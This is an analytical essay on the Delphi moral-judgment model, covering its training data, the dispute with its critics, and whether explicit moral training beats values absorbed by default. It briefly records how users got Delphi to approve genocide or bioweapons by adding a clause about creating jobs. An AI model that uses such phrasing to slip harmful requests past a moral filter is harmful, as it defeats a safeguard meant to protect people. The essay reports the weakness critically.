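# How the Builders of Delphi Defended Teaching Machines Morality

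## What Delphi was and what its critics said

Delphi is a language model that gives a moral judgment, such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay", on a situation described to it. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, and at the University of Washington released it in October 2021, along with a website where anyone could type in a situation and read the result. Critics mocked many of its judgments, but their more serious objection was that nobody should build such a system. The argument lasted more than three years.

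The builders described their work in three papers. Liwei Jiang, Jena Hwang and eight colleagues posted the first, *Delphi*, on 14 October 2021. They rewrote it with several new co-authors in July 2022 as *Can machines learn morality?* and revised it again for the journal Nature Machine Intelligence, which published it in January 2025 as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*.

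Two distinctions recur throughout the argument. The first is between descriptive and prescriptive (or "normative") statements. A descriptive statement reports what people judge to be right or wrong, as in Jiang and colleagues' example, "people think abandoning babies is bad". A prescriptive statement asserts that abandoning babies is bad. The second distinction is between bottom-up systems, which learn moral patterns from many judged examples, and top-down systems, which apply stated principles or rules to cases, as people do with the Golden Rule or the Hippocratic Oath. The builders have presented Delphi from the start as descriptive and bottom-up.

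### How the builders made it

Delphi is built on T5-11B, a general language model from Google that takes in one piece of text and puts out another. T5-11B has 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Nicholas Lourie and colleagues had trained it further on Rainbow, a suite of question sets about physical and social common sense, and called the result Unicorn. Delphi's builders started from Unicorn because moral verdicts often depend on facts about the world. Jiang and colleagues point out in the journal article that one has to know what a live socket does to judge whether one may ask a child to touch it with a coin.

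To add the last layer, the moral one, the builders trained Unicorn on the Commonsense Norm Bank, or Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments. Training took four passes through the data and about 72 hours on Google's specialized chips. When the builders skipped Unicorn and trained T5-11B directly on Norm Bank, the results were only slightly worse. The common-sense layer therefore mattered less than one might expect, and much of the dispute about Delphi concerns Norm Bank.

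Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, the fullest critique of the project, set out the training goal in a formula. Norm Bank is a list of N pairs (sₙ, jₙ), where sₙ is the text of a situation and jₙ is the recorded judgment on it. The model assigns a probability p(j | s) to each possible judgment j on a situation s, and training adjusts the parameters so as to make this sum as small as possible:

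−Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ), taken over all N pairs.

The sum shrinks as the model gives higher probability to the recorded judgments. The formula has no term for whether a judgment is correct. Talat and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly trained model could only reproduce the answers one would have got by polling the people behind the data when they made their judgments.

### What went in and what came out

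Users could query Delphi in two main ways. In free-form mode, they described an action, either plainly or as a question ("should I yell at my coworker?"). Delphi returned a short phrase and a class label, which was positive, negative or "discretionary" (up to the individual). The phrase was "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" again for "killing a bear to please a child". In yes/no mode, users entered a statement containing a judgment, and Delphi returned agreement or disagreement plus a phrase. For example, it responded to "Women cannot be scientists" with "no, women can".

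The 2021 release also had a relative mode, which compared two actions. One published result was that stabbing someone "with a cheeseburger" is more acceptable than stabbing someone "over a cheeseburger". The builders later removed this mode from the demo, and in the 2022 paper they moved it to an appendix on the grounds that such comparisons were not Delphi's intended use.

For these modes, the builders converted five existing datasets into a common question-and-answer form. The judgments in all five came from crowdworkers, who are paid per task, usually through Amazon Mechanical Turk, to write or label data.

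- Social Chemistry supplied about 1.45 million items on everyday manners and norms. Its makers took 104,000 situations from two Reddit forums ("Am I the Asshole?" and Confessions), the Dear Abby advice column and a corpus of short stories. Crowdworkers then wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about them, each of which joins a judgment ("it's rude") to an action ("running the blender at 5am").
- Moral Stories supplied 144,000 items and, above all, context. In each story a character pursues some intention by a moral or an immoral action, so that the model could learn from actions with a situation and a motive attached.
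- ETHICS, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, supplied 21,000 items. Delphi's builders used only its one- and two-sentence scenarios about commonsense morality, which Hendrycks and colleagues had picked to be uncontroversial.
- The Social Bias Inference Corpus supplied 28,000 social media posts with labels for offensiveness. The builders recast each post as an act of saying or posting something, in order to teach the model that racist and sexist remarks are wrong.
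- Scruples supplied 28,000 pairs of actions in which crowdworkers had marked the less ethical one. It served only the relative mode.

The 1.7 million training items considerably outnumber the judgments people made, because the builders rephrased the same material to produce more items. Each action in Moral Stories could appear in six forms, with or without its situation and intention, as a description or as a question. For the yes/no mode, they took rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", reversed the judgment by a largely automatic procedure ("it is rude to protect the feelings of others"), and trained the model to agree with the original and reject the reversal. They also added grammatical noise ("ate pizza", "eat pizza") to make the model less sensitive to wording.

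Social Chemistry supplies nearly nine-tenths of Delphi's training data, including all of the yes/no data, and Moral Stories also took its norms from Social Chemistry. Delphi's idea of common sense therefore depends largely on one dataset. Reddit is also a major source. According to Talat and colleagues, every source dataset drew at least some of its situations from that site.

It is also debatable how much of Norm Bank concerns morality. Talat and colleagues noted that Delphi answered "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is health advice, and "you shouldn't" for a Mormon drinking coffee, which reflects a religious rule. In the journal article, Jiang and colleagues defended including both moral norms and social conventions, saying they had done so on purpose and citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between the two. That is reasonable for a study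 of social norms in general, but it fits less well with calling the result a moral sense.

### The release and the dispute

Jiang, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, announced the first paper on Twitter, where users shared it more than a thousand times, according to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us*. The demo, called Ask Delphi, immediately attracted many users. In *Ask Delphi*, a note dated 17 October, Downes (2021) found it generally good, with some poor answers to trickier questions and a few failures from overload. AI2 (2021) put the launch in November in its newsletter, which must be a mistake. In the same newsletter, AI2 reported millions of inputs in the first few weeks, and by mid-2022 the total had passed four million.

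Many visitors came to find Delphi's mistakes. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* collected its verdicts on buying Christmas presents for one's own children. Delphi called spending $15 reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. Other users found that adding a pleasant-sounding clause could make Delphi approve of almost any atrocity, and TechRadar ran a headline about Delphi justifying a biological weapon if it created jobs. The builders later confirmed the pattern with their own example, in which Delphi rated "performing genocide" as wrong, but as okay if it creates jobs.

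The way AI2 introduced the system caused part of the trouble. According to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*, it led many people outside the field to think that AI2 was building a replacement for human arbiters of right and wrong. Yejin Choi, the professor who led the project, called the reaction irrational. The team added disclaimers to the demo and wrote a post for the AI2 blog about what it had learned from the release.

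In November 2021, Zeerak Talat and five colleagues, most of them researchers in language technology, posted a scholarly response, *A Word on Machine Ethics*, with Delphi as its single case study. In the peer-reviewed version, which appeared at a leading computational linguistics conference in July 2022, they went further and argued against the whole task of predicting moral judgments from text. They called any model built for that task "unsafe at any accuracy" (an echo of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on dangerous cars), so in their view fixing Delphi's worst answers would not help.

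Delphi's builders posted their rewritten paper on 12 July 2022, the week of that conference. The co-authors now included a moral philosopher, Regina Rini of York University in Canada; critics had complained that the first version represented almost exclusively the views of computer scientists. In a section on counterarguments, the builders addressed four questions: what it means to call Delphi descriptive, whether it reinforces prevailing norms, whether its builders must assume that moral truths are objective, and whether consistent principles can come out of contradictory judgments. In two of the four answers, they named Talat and colleagues as the opponents. They also introduced Delphi+, a version retrained with added judgments on queries from the public demo, many of them about social identity.

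The two sides kept talking. In December 2023, Jiang and Talat (2023) gave a joint talk at a workshop in Singapore, *On the Outcomes of Scientific Disagreements on Machine Morality*, about how the conflict had shaped their research. The publisher received the journal article ten days later and accepted it in December 2024. The article added Delphi-Hybrid, which combines Delphi's predictions with symbolic moral rules and uses optimization to resolve conflicts between them. The builders connected this to reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit each other. They also described Delphi more carefully. In 2021 they had called it the first unified model of descriptive ethics, but in the journal they describe it as a system that predicts the moral judgments of US participants.

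### The charges

Talat and colleagues made most of the important criticisms of Delphi. Its builders or their allies have replied to five of them, and the sections below cover those replies.

- The task is unnecessary. Engineers made cars safer with seat belts, which need no understanding of ethics, and they can make AI systems safer in the same direct way while people keep the moral decisions.
- Delphi prescribes while its builders claim only to describe. A judgment that an act is wrong already tells people how they ought to behave, whatever the intention behind it.
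- Averaging opinions is not ethics. The mean of many guesses can come close to the weight of an ox, but moral questions have no such measurable answer, and moral views improve through debate and dissent from the majority.
- The annotators are unrepresentative. Most of those whose background is on record were white and American, and their judgments stand in for everyone's.
- Nobody is accountable. The crowdworkers have no control over what the model does with their judgments, a model cannot answer for anything, and a person on the receiving end of a verdict has nobody to argue with.

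Critics also objected that a line of text leaves out most of what people consider when they judge, so the verdict can depend on the phrasing. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment by Kathryn Francis and colleagues in which participants resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. Delphi was sensitive to much smaller changes, judging practicing drums okay at 12:15pm but rude at 12:30pm. Another objection was that the model does not understand what it reads. In the relative mode's "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger," the cheeseburger may be the weapon or something the victim has, and nobody can tell which reading Delphi judged. The builders mostly granted both points, and their 2022 paper lists inconsistent predictions and weak language understanding among Delphi's limitations.

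Delphi was the most prominent target of this criticism but not the only one. AI2 also ran *Norms*, a demo of models trained to reproduce people's judgments of anecdotes. Talat and colleagues aimed many of the same objections at Hendrycks and colleagues, who had trained models on their ETHICS dataset. They thought both teams had moved from measuring the moral content of text to producing moral prescriptions. They distinguished the two, however, because ETHICS ties most of its examples to named schools of thought, such as utilitarianism (which judges acts by the well-being they produce) or deontology (which judges them by duties), whereas Delphi's builders had written in 2021 that applying such theories to complex real-life situations was "arbitrary and simplistic". Talat and colleagues countered that remark by quoting Hendrycks and colleagues, who had warned computer scientists not to reinvent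 ethics from scratch.

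## The argument that machines already make moral decisions

Delphi's critics thought the whole task unnecessary. The builders' first defense is that machines already make decisions that call for a moral sense, whether or not anyone has given them one. They make this case in the opening paragraphs of all three papers, and it comes to the following:

1. AI systems now in use make decisions with moral weight. The examples that Jiang and colleagues give in the journal article are résumé screening, self-driving cars and chatbots that people use as decision aids.
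2. Regulation and human supervision cannot fully control these systems, because the systems are too fast, too complex and in use on too large a scale.
3. A moral sense inside the systems could catch at least some of what those controls miss.
4. Researchers should therefore find out how to build one.

The builders state the first two premises but mostly leave the third unsaid. The argument is weakest here, where they move from the gaps in oversight to a need for "additional mechanisms" and from there to Delphi.

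### How the wording changed

The argument became more modest between 2021 and 2025.

| Version | What AI systems decide | The trouble with oversight | What researchers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Who gets an interview or a loan, when to fire a weapon | The speed and scale of full automation are "enticing" | Give machines the ability to make moral decisions |
| 2022 | Who gets an interview, how a car drives | Speed, scale and complexity leave oversight "incomplete" | Find additional ways to align AI with human values, norms and morals |
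| 2025 | The same, plus what chatbots tell people who rely on them | The same | Find additional ways to build AI "informed by human values" |

The 2021 paper *Delphi* begins with warnings from Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell about superintelligent AI without a moral compass. On human oversight, the builders wrote that military forces may not want to give up an edge to a less principled or more automated adversary, so people will hand over decisions even where they could keep them. The prediction is plausible, but it is an awkward reason for building moral machines, because an army that drops human control to save time would presumably also drop a moral check that sometimes kept its weapons from firing.

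By 2022, Jiang and colleagues had dropped superintelligence and weapons from their argument, which was now about what oversight can achieve. They also defended teaching machines morality on the grounds that regulation has limits, because the models cannot detect the biases in their own training data.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) also argued against treating machine ethics as a problem for the distant future. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, which introduced the ETHICS dataset, they wrote that researchers could already measure how well language models predict ordinary moral judgments and could make progress from there. Their argument depends much less on what deployed systems do, so most of the objections below do not affect it.

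Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Computational ethics*, came closer to the Delphi argument. (Sydney Levine, who shared the lead on that paper, later co-authored the Delphi journal article.) They thought the claim that moral AI is inevitable was a weak justification for it, since death and taxes are inevitable too. They drew a different lesson, that people build solutions as needs arise. For example, a worldwide shortage of caregivers will bring robots into nursing homes, where they will face moral tradeoffs. If the ability to reason morally helps those robots do less harm and better protect patients' autonomy, that is a reason to give it to them. This argument is more careful than the Delphi version because it states that condition explicitly, and someone would have to test whether it holds.

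### Moral consequences and moral judgment

The first premise can mean either that machines make decisions that help or harm people, or that they make decisions that require moral judgment. Jim Davies, a cognitive scientist sympathetic to Delphi, wrote in Nautilus that AIs now have to make moral choices of their own, then corrected this to choices with significant consequences for human welfare, which is the first meaning. His example of a bank's software blocking a credit card fits only that meaning. The software makes no moral judgment when it estimates whether a purchase is unusual, though a wrong estimate can leave a customer stranded.

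Three years before Delphi, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) drew this distinction in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, separating machines that behave acceptably, which they called ethically aligned, from machines with a capacity for ethical reasoning. One of their examples is a system that watches patients through a camera, infers their blood sugar and offers insulin when the level reaches a threshold. Its decisions matter a great deal, but the difficult part is the factual task of reading blood sugar from video. The ethical part is a single rule that somebody wrote in advance. They contrast this system with a care robot that has to learn when protecting a patient's health should outweigh the patient's right to refuse medicine.

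A complicated environment does not by itself create a need for moral reasoning. Cave and colleagues describe an automated factory in which the only moral concern is that the machines stop when a person walks in. Detecting the person may be hard, but deciding what to do next is easy. In their view, ethical reasoning becomes important under what they call moral complexity, which has two conditions:

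- human ethicists cannot write down a general and fully specific principle for the decisions in question, and
- the system may meet an open-ended range of morally different situations, so that nobody can list them beforehand.

This seems to be the right test for the builders' examples, and not all of them pass it. Self-driving cars are a mixed case. Stopping for a pedestrian resembles the factory example. But deciding how readily to brake for something that might be a pedestrian means weighing the risk of a false alarm against the risk of failing to detect a person. Cave and colleagues think such weighing can require ethical reasoning when designers cannot specify the situations in advance.

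People can settle some moral questions before a machine faces them. Awad and colleagues note that a German commission, set up in 2016, prohibited self-driving cars from using victims' ages to decide whom to save. Surveys found that the public was typically willing to spare the young over the old. A model trained on public opinion would probably have learned the preference the commission ruled out.

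### A résumé screener, worked through

Résumé screening is the only example that appears in all three papers. The builders cite a 2018 Reuters report about a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped. Amazon's engineers had trained the tool on résumés from the previous ten years, mostly from men. The tool learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

The decision clearly had moral consequences, but it is much less clear that a verdict-giving model would have detected them. Delphi needs a description of a situation, and a screener of this kind produces a score. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi labels it "sexist" to hire a man over a better-qualified woman because women tend to take parental leave. That is a good answer, but the description already includes the discrimination and its motive. Anyone able to write that sentence about Amazon's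 tool would already have found the problem. The builders were aware of this difficulty, and in 2022 they used the same verdict to illustrate an open question about how a decision-making system could use Delphi's verdicts.

An audit would have done better. Awad and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers submit résumés that are identical except for the applicant's gender, a method that social scientists developed for studying human employers and have begun to apply to hiring algorithms. If f(r, g) is the score for résumé r with gender signal g, the auditor estimates the average of

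f(r, man) − f(r, woman)

over many résumés. An average well away from zero means that gender affects the score, whatever the inner workings of the system. The method has its limits. It finds only the effects that the auditor thinks to vary, so a test that changed first names alone could have missed the chess club.

A rule against using gender would not have been enough, because the tool picked up gender from other words. A rule about results, such as comparing the shares of men and women who pass the screen, would have been more useful, although a gap can have innocent causes and somebody would have to investigate it. A human reviewer who saw one rejected résumé at a time would probably have missed the pattern. Amazon's staff found it by looking at how the tool rated candidates overall, and the company eventually gave the tool up. Human supervision therefore worked slowly in the builders'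 own example, but it did work.

The same problem affects an example in the 2021 paper. A question-answering system that is told only that Amy and Adam are neighbors mostly picks Adam as more likely to become a CEO. The bias appears when someone compares answers across many names, because no single answer of "Adam" is wrong. A model that judges one situation at a time is badly placed to make that comparison.

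Hiring still requires moral judgment, because somebody has to decide that gender should not count and that experience should. But people can make that decision once, in advance, and then check whether the system follows it. A verdict model might help where the moral content is already in words, for instance if a recruiter instructs the software to leave out applicants with young children. It could also evaluate the reasons that newer screeners that write text give for their scores. Those reasons would help only if they reflected how the screener reached the score, a condition Cave and colleagues set for any machine's explanation of itself.

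### Do regulation and supervision fall short?

The second premise, as the builders now word it, is hard to deny, because no form of oversight is complete. But a claim this weak shows only that some further measure would be welcome, and that measure could be better audits or more inspectors instead of teaching machines morality.

The builders also offer little evidence for it. The works they cite on human supervision include one about an interactive tool for separating sounds in a recording and another about a game in which people write questions to expose a model's weaknesses. Both show people working with learning systems, but neither shows supervisors of hiring software or self-driving cars being overwhelmed.

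Cave and colleagues suggest a more exact account of where supervision is difficult. They compare a medical system that recommends patients for one cancer treatment with a system that manages all the treatment decisions in a hospital. People can supervise the first by its results. If fewer patients die or suffer, both from untreated tumors and from needless treatment, there is good reason to trust it, even if it cannot explain itself. The second has to decide which groups of patients come first, and people have no agreed measure of how well it does this. On this account, the main obstacle to supervision is the lack of an agreed standard to check against, rather than speed or scale, since people can use statistics to check even a fast system. This is a problem for the builders, because a moral model would be hardest to check in the same places.

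Awad and colleagues take the pace of AI more seriously as a problem for regulators, but their remedies differ from Delphi. One is "adaptive regulation", meaning policies designed to be updated regularly or automatically. Another is "oversight programs", algorithms that monitor and audit other algorithms. These would let oversight speed up while remaining outside the systems it governs. They add that such programs need ethical principles to guide them, so moral questions still arise, but at a different point, where people may find them easier to inspect.

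Scale is also a problem for any moral component, Cave and colleagues point out, because a small but systematic mistake becomes serious when one manufacturer's system runs worldwide. They also warn that a capacity for moral reasoning may be easy to corrupt, and urge designers not to reintroduce the problems that machine ethics was supposed to solve. Delphi's approval of genocide that creates jobs is the kind of failure they had in mind, since a person could get a harmful request approved just by finding the right phrasing.

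### Seat belts and the assumed future

The critics use their seat-belt analogy to attack the third premise, arguing that if engineers can build safety in directly, the systems need no moral sense of their own. Talat and colleagues took the distinction from Cave and colleagues, who used a car with a seat belt as an example of a machine that has safety features but does not reason about what those features should be. For language models, Talat and colleagues point to existing research that looks for demographic bias by analyzing the models, their training and their data, which does not require the models to have a sense of ethics.

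The seat belt analogy works well for résumé screening, where people know what harm to look for and can design a check against it, but less well when the moral questions are complex. A seat belt does one job in every crash, and its designers knew what that job was, but nobody can say in advance what people will ask a chatbot. A user may want to know whether to report a brother to the police or whether to tell a dying parent the truth. Any reply, including a refusal, treats the user well or badly. Fixed rules can cover some topics but not all.

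Talat and colleagues would answer that people should make such decisions themselves. They accuse Delphi's builders of basing their work on "a particular future" in which technology has to depend on automated moral judgments, without human involvement. They see the same assumption in the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected public opinion on how self-driving cars should behave in unavoidable accidents. In the future they prefer, models mainly help people make decisions and need no more ethics than a seat belt does.

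The charge was fair to the 2021 paper, which called full automation enticing and proposed to give machines the ability to make moral decisions, but it was less fair to the later ones. In 2022 Jiang and colleagues wrote that humans, not algorithms, should decide whether, when and how to apply a model's moral sense in automated decisions, and they supported regulation to prevent misuse. They also wrote that moral models could complement regulation by alerting humans to intervene when something ethically questionable comes up, such as a call for violence.

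This is the builders' best answer, because it keeps a person involved and addresses a real shortage of human attention. It also changes the argument, because the moral model is now a supervisor's tool and the system that makes the decisions need not have any moral sense.

The alarm's usefulness depends on its error rates for this task, which the builders do not report. Delphi matched crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of test items. Suppose, for illustration, that it caught 92.8% of calls for violence and wrongly flagged 7.2% of everything else, and that one message in a thousand was a real call for violence. Out of a million messages, it would raise about 930 correct alarms and 72,000 false ones, so nearly 99% of the alarms a reviewer checked would be false. Engineers could set a stricter threshold and accept more misses, and a model trained for this one task would probably do better. But a good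 score on a balanced test is not enough to show that the alarm would reduce human supervisors' work.

### Chatbots and agents since 2025

The builders' newest example, the chatbot as decision aid, had thin support in the journal article. Jiang and colleagues support their claim that millions of people rely on chatbots in this way with a January 2024 CNBC story about the industries in which OpenAI's chief executive thought ChatGPT most useful. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues have since published better figures in *How People Use ChatGPT* (September 2025). They found that about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT some 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. They classed 1.9% of messages as concerning relationships and personal reflection, which comes to roughly 340 million a week. They did not count moral questions separately, and some surely fall under other headings, such as advice about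 work.

Software agents, which carry out tasks in many successive steps, are relevant to the premise about supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that new users of the company's programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People seem to have been moving from approving every action to watching and stepping in. This is still supervision, but it leaves more steps that nobody checks beforehand.

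This evidence considerably strengthens the first premise. Chatbots meet both of Cave and colleagues' conditions for moral complexity, and do so on a scale that nobody could have claimed for résumé screeners in 2021. The evidence also gives the second premise some support, since nobody can review hundreds of millions of personal conversations a week before the replies go out. It does not bear on the third premise, because a chatbot that advises people on their lives needs some way of handling moral questions well, but could get this from general training, written rules or a habit of sending people to someone better placed to help. The builders still had to show that training on moral verdicts adds something to these methods.

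## Explicit moral training compared with values absorbed by default

A language model picks up moral attitudes from its training text, whether or not anyone intends it. The builders' second defense is that developers should therefore train it openly on people's moral judgments instead of leaving its moral stance to chance. In 2022 Jiang and colleagues wrote that the poor judgment of off-the-shelf language models, which had no further training on moral judgments, confirmed "the need for explicitly teaching machines moral sense".

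Researchers can test this argument more directly than the one about oversight, because it implies that a model with moral training will judge better than a model without it. How much such a test proves depends on the comparison model. In 2021 that was GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to continue text, so its moral stance was left to chance. The journal article adds GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further on people's ratings of its answers, so Jiang and colleagues widened the claim, writing that scale and "general alignment" are not enough by themselves. In 2022 they thought that default training gives a model only minimal knowledge of human morality, but by 2025 they conceded that it gives "some moral sense".

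### What "explicit" means

Moral training could be explicit in several ways:

- **Labels.** The model trains on cases that people have marked as right, wrong, rude and so on.
- **Written principles.** Somebody has set down the standards that the model is supposed to follow.
- **Inspection.** People can see how the model gets from a case to a verdict.

Delphi's moral training is explicit only in its labels. Norm Bank contains many rules of thumb that look like principles, but training treats each one as another question with an answer, and nothing in the data ranks them. Jiang and colleagues give the example of "lying to protect my loved one's feelings", where a rule against lying conflicts with a rule against hurting people. Delphi gives a verdict on such hard cases, but whatever weighting produces it is spread over 11 billion parameters, and the builders call the neural model "opaque".

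Researchers can request Norm Bank and read it, which they can't do with GPT-4's training data. But nobody could have learned from reading it that Delphi would approve of genocide that creates jobs. Calling Delphi's training "explicit" suggests that people know what the model learned, when they know only what it was given to learn from. The case for this kind of explicit training therefore depends on whether the labels lead to better verdicts.

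### The main comparison

The builders tested Delphi on 1,000 Norm Bank items that they had kept out of training. Three crowdworkers rated whether each of its short answers was plausible, and the majority accepted 92.8% of them. The journal article describes this figure as the share of answers that match crowdworkers' labels, but plausibility is a looser standard, since a rater may well accept "it's okay" for an item labeled "it's good".

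The builders also scored the class labels automatically. In free-form mode they did this once with all three classes and once with "positive" and "discretionary" merged, because they thought the boundary between those two was often unclear. (Delphi labels eating apples discretionary, for example, although one could call it good.)

| Model | Overall | Free-form, two classes | Free-form, three classes |
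|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 92.8% | 93.5% | 80.4% |
| GPT-3 with 30 examples | 82.8% | 68.9% | 49.9% |
| GPT-3 with 3 examples | 75.2% | 67.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-3 without examples | 60.2% | 52.3% | 41.7% |
| GPT-3.5 without examples | 79.4% | | |
| GPT-4 without examples | 79.5% | | |
| Always giving the commonest label | | 66.1% | 40.6% |

The "examples" are judged items that the builders put in the prompt ahead of the question. They leave the model's parameters unchanged.

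GPT-3's 60.2% is not directly comparable with Delphi's 92.8%, because it is the average of two automatic scores, whereas Delphi's figure is an average of human ratings. The mismatch does not favor Delphi, which would average about 95.8% on the same automatic scores. To test GPT-3, the builders attached a description of each possible label to the action and took the combination to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability. With two classes, GPT-3 did worse than a program that always gives the same answer, which suggests that the method failed to bring out much of what GPT-3 had learned.

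Thirty examples raised GPT-3 to 82.8%. So few short examples can hardly have taught it much about morality, but they could show it what kind of answer was wanted. So more than 20 points of the original gap of nearly 33 seem to come from how the builders asked the question. The remaining 10 points are a better estimate of what Norm Bank added on this measure.

GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples, lower than GPT-3 with 30 examples, even though GPT-4 was much stronger at nearly everything else. This is most likely because the test partly measures familiarity with how Norm Bank labels things. That would also explain why the gap is widest with three classes, where a model has to know which harmless acts crowdworkers call good and which they leave to the individual. Comparing Delphi with GPT-4 given 30 examples would have been more informative.

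Delphi also had an advantage because it had trained on nearly 1.4 million items with the same origins and templates as the test items. A high score shows that it could extend what it had learned to new cases of the same kind, which is an achievement for a model of that size. The score is much weaker evidence of how well Delphi would handle other kinds of cases.

The test counts agreement with crowdworkers as correct, so it can show that one model predicts their judgments better than another. Concluding that the model has better moral judgment requires assuming that the crowdworkers are right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* also pointed out that the training method needs a representative sample of situations that call for moral judgment, and that it is unclear how anyone would recognize such a sample. A question like "should I do my homework?" may be about the person's desires, goals or obligations,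 and only the last of these makes it a moral question. It is unclear what an accuracy score over such a mixture shows about a model's moral sense.

### Tests beyond the training data

The builders tried to test Delphi independently of Norm Bank by writing 259 new situations, starting with a simple action and changing the context bit by bit. Delphi got 88.7% right, while GPT-3 got 72.6% with 30 examples and 75.4% with three. The builders report a lead of 16.1 points, but that is over the weaker GPT-3 version. The lead over the better one is 13.3 points. With 259 items, sampling error alone is about 4 points either way on Delphi's score, so even the smaller lead is too large to put down to luck.

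The individual answers show that Delphi's advantage over GPT-3 came from adjusting its judgments to context. Both models disapproved of mowing the lawn at night, but only Delphi dropped the objection for someone who lives in the middle of nowhere. GPT-3 tended to keep its first verdict as the context grew, and it called exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child "good". When added context changed people's judgment of an action, Delphi's judgment always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it also moved by a similar amount. These responses to context are better evidence for moral training than the main comparison, although Delphi's builders also wrote the test.

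To test how much training this took, the builders trained a smaller base model, T5-large, on different shares of Norm Bank. It reached 86.9% with 0.1% of the data, or about 1,400 items, and 93.2% with all of it, a gain of 6.3 points. These are automatic scores on about 98,600 test items, so they cannot be compared with the 92.8%.

The kind of item mattered more than the number. T5-large scored 87.1% after training on simple actions such as "speaking", which make up about 7% of Norm Bank. It scored 89.7% after training on a mixed sample one-seventh that size, which included actions in context such as "speaking loudly in a library". The builders conclude that more data and more varied data both help. But if 1,400 judgments produce most of the gain, the model probably had much of the relevant knowledge already, and training mainly taught it to express that knowledge as verdicts.

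The builders' cleanest evidence is the transfer test. They fine-tuned Delphi, Unicorn (the common-sense model they had trained Delphi from) and plain T5-11B on 100 examples from each of the five tasks in the ETHICS benchmark. Delphi differs from Unicorn only in its Norm Bank training, so any difference in their results should come from that training.

| ETHICS task | Delphi | Unicorn | T5-11B | Delphi's relative gain over the better rival |
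|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 55.6% | 47.6% | 33.9% | 17% |
| Deontology | 49.6% | 24.7% | 16.9% | 101% |
| Virtue | 29.5% | 20.1% | 1.6% | 47% |
| Utilitarianism | 84.9% | 80.3% | 82.8% | 3% |
| Common sense | 81.0% | 72.8% | 69.9% | 11% |

Delphi came first on every task and on the harder version of each. The journal article reports these results as relative improvements of 2.5% to 100.9%, which sound more impressive than the scores. Delphi still failed half of the deontology test and 70% of the virtue test. Those two tests and the justice test give a model credit only if it answers every item in a group of four or five similar ones correctly. If errors were independent, Delphi's 49.6% on deontology would mean it answered about 84% of single items correctly, and Unicorn's 24.7% would mean about 70%. The doubled score would then correspond to a gain of about 14 percentage points in single-item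 accuracy, which is still substantial.

The common-sense result is less convincing than the others because Norm Bank includes short scenarios from that part of ETHICS, while the other four tasks were new to Delphi. On utilitarianism, where a model has to rank two situations, Delphi beat plain T5-11B by only 2.1 points. Training on everyday verdicts apparently carries over well to questions about obligations but hardly at all to this kind of ranking.

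### Moral knowledge without moral labels

In the same journal that later published Delphi, a group in Darmstadt had reported that language models hold moral information without any moral training. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, studied BERT, an early Google model that had learned mostly from English books and Wikipedia. They proceeded as follows:

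1. They chose a set of verbs that earlier work had found to be clearly positive, clearly negative or neutral, such as "help", "steal" and "lie".
2. They put each verb into several questions, such as "Should I lie?", and turned every question into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the direction m along which these vectors differ most.
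4. They scored any new phrase, with vector u, by its position along that direction: score(u) = u · m.

They then divided each score by the largest absolute score, which belonged to "killing people", so that every phrase fell between −1 and 1. "Killing time" scored 0.4 and "killing people" −1.0, so the score reflects more than the verb.

To check BERT's scores, the researchers asked people yes-or-no questions about the same actions. The correlation between the scores and people's answers was 0.78 for 29 students and 0.79 for 234 crowdworkers, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also tested the scores on 966 pairs of statements from ETHICS, in which a small change makes an innocent act wrong, such as shooting at a person instead of a paper target. The scores identified the better act in 84.16% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Delphi's common-sense test was a different task, so the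 two systems' percentages do not show which is better.

BERT's moral ratings were also rather crude. It rated eating meat at −0.6, close to stealing, while crowdworkers rated it at 0.8. It rated helping old people at only 0.1, whereas people gave it 0.8 or 0.9. The method also needed some human guidance, because someone who already knew which verbs were morally charged had to choose them. When Schramowski and colleagues picked the verbs at random, the resulting direction had at most a moderate correlation with people's answers. But choosing verbs is very little moral supervision compared with Delphi's 1.7 million judgments.

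This result weakens the Delphi argument by suggesting that a model can acquire a moral sense without labels, since BERT had most of the obvious distinctions without them. Jiang and colleagues cite it in the journal article when they concede the point about implicit learning. But the result also supports their argument, because a model can contain moral information and still write terrible things. In the same study, Schramowski and colleagues used BERT's moral direction to filter what GPT-2 wrote. Given harmless opening sentences, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 29% of them without the filter and for 7% with it. GPT-2 had presumably picked up similar associations from its own training text, but they did not prevent the toxic output, and someone had to deliberately apply that knowledge to the model's behavior.

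The most defensible version of the builders' claim is a weaker one, that deliberate training makes a model use moral distinctions it has mostly learned already. This version leaves open whether a large collection of verdicts is the best way to train the model.

### How later models judge

Schramowski and colleagues expected better language models to pick up more accurate moral information as a side effect. Later results mostly support this, though some of the improvement comes from laboratories training the models to behave well.

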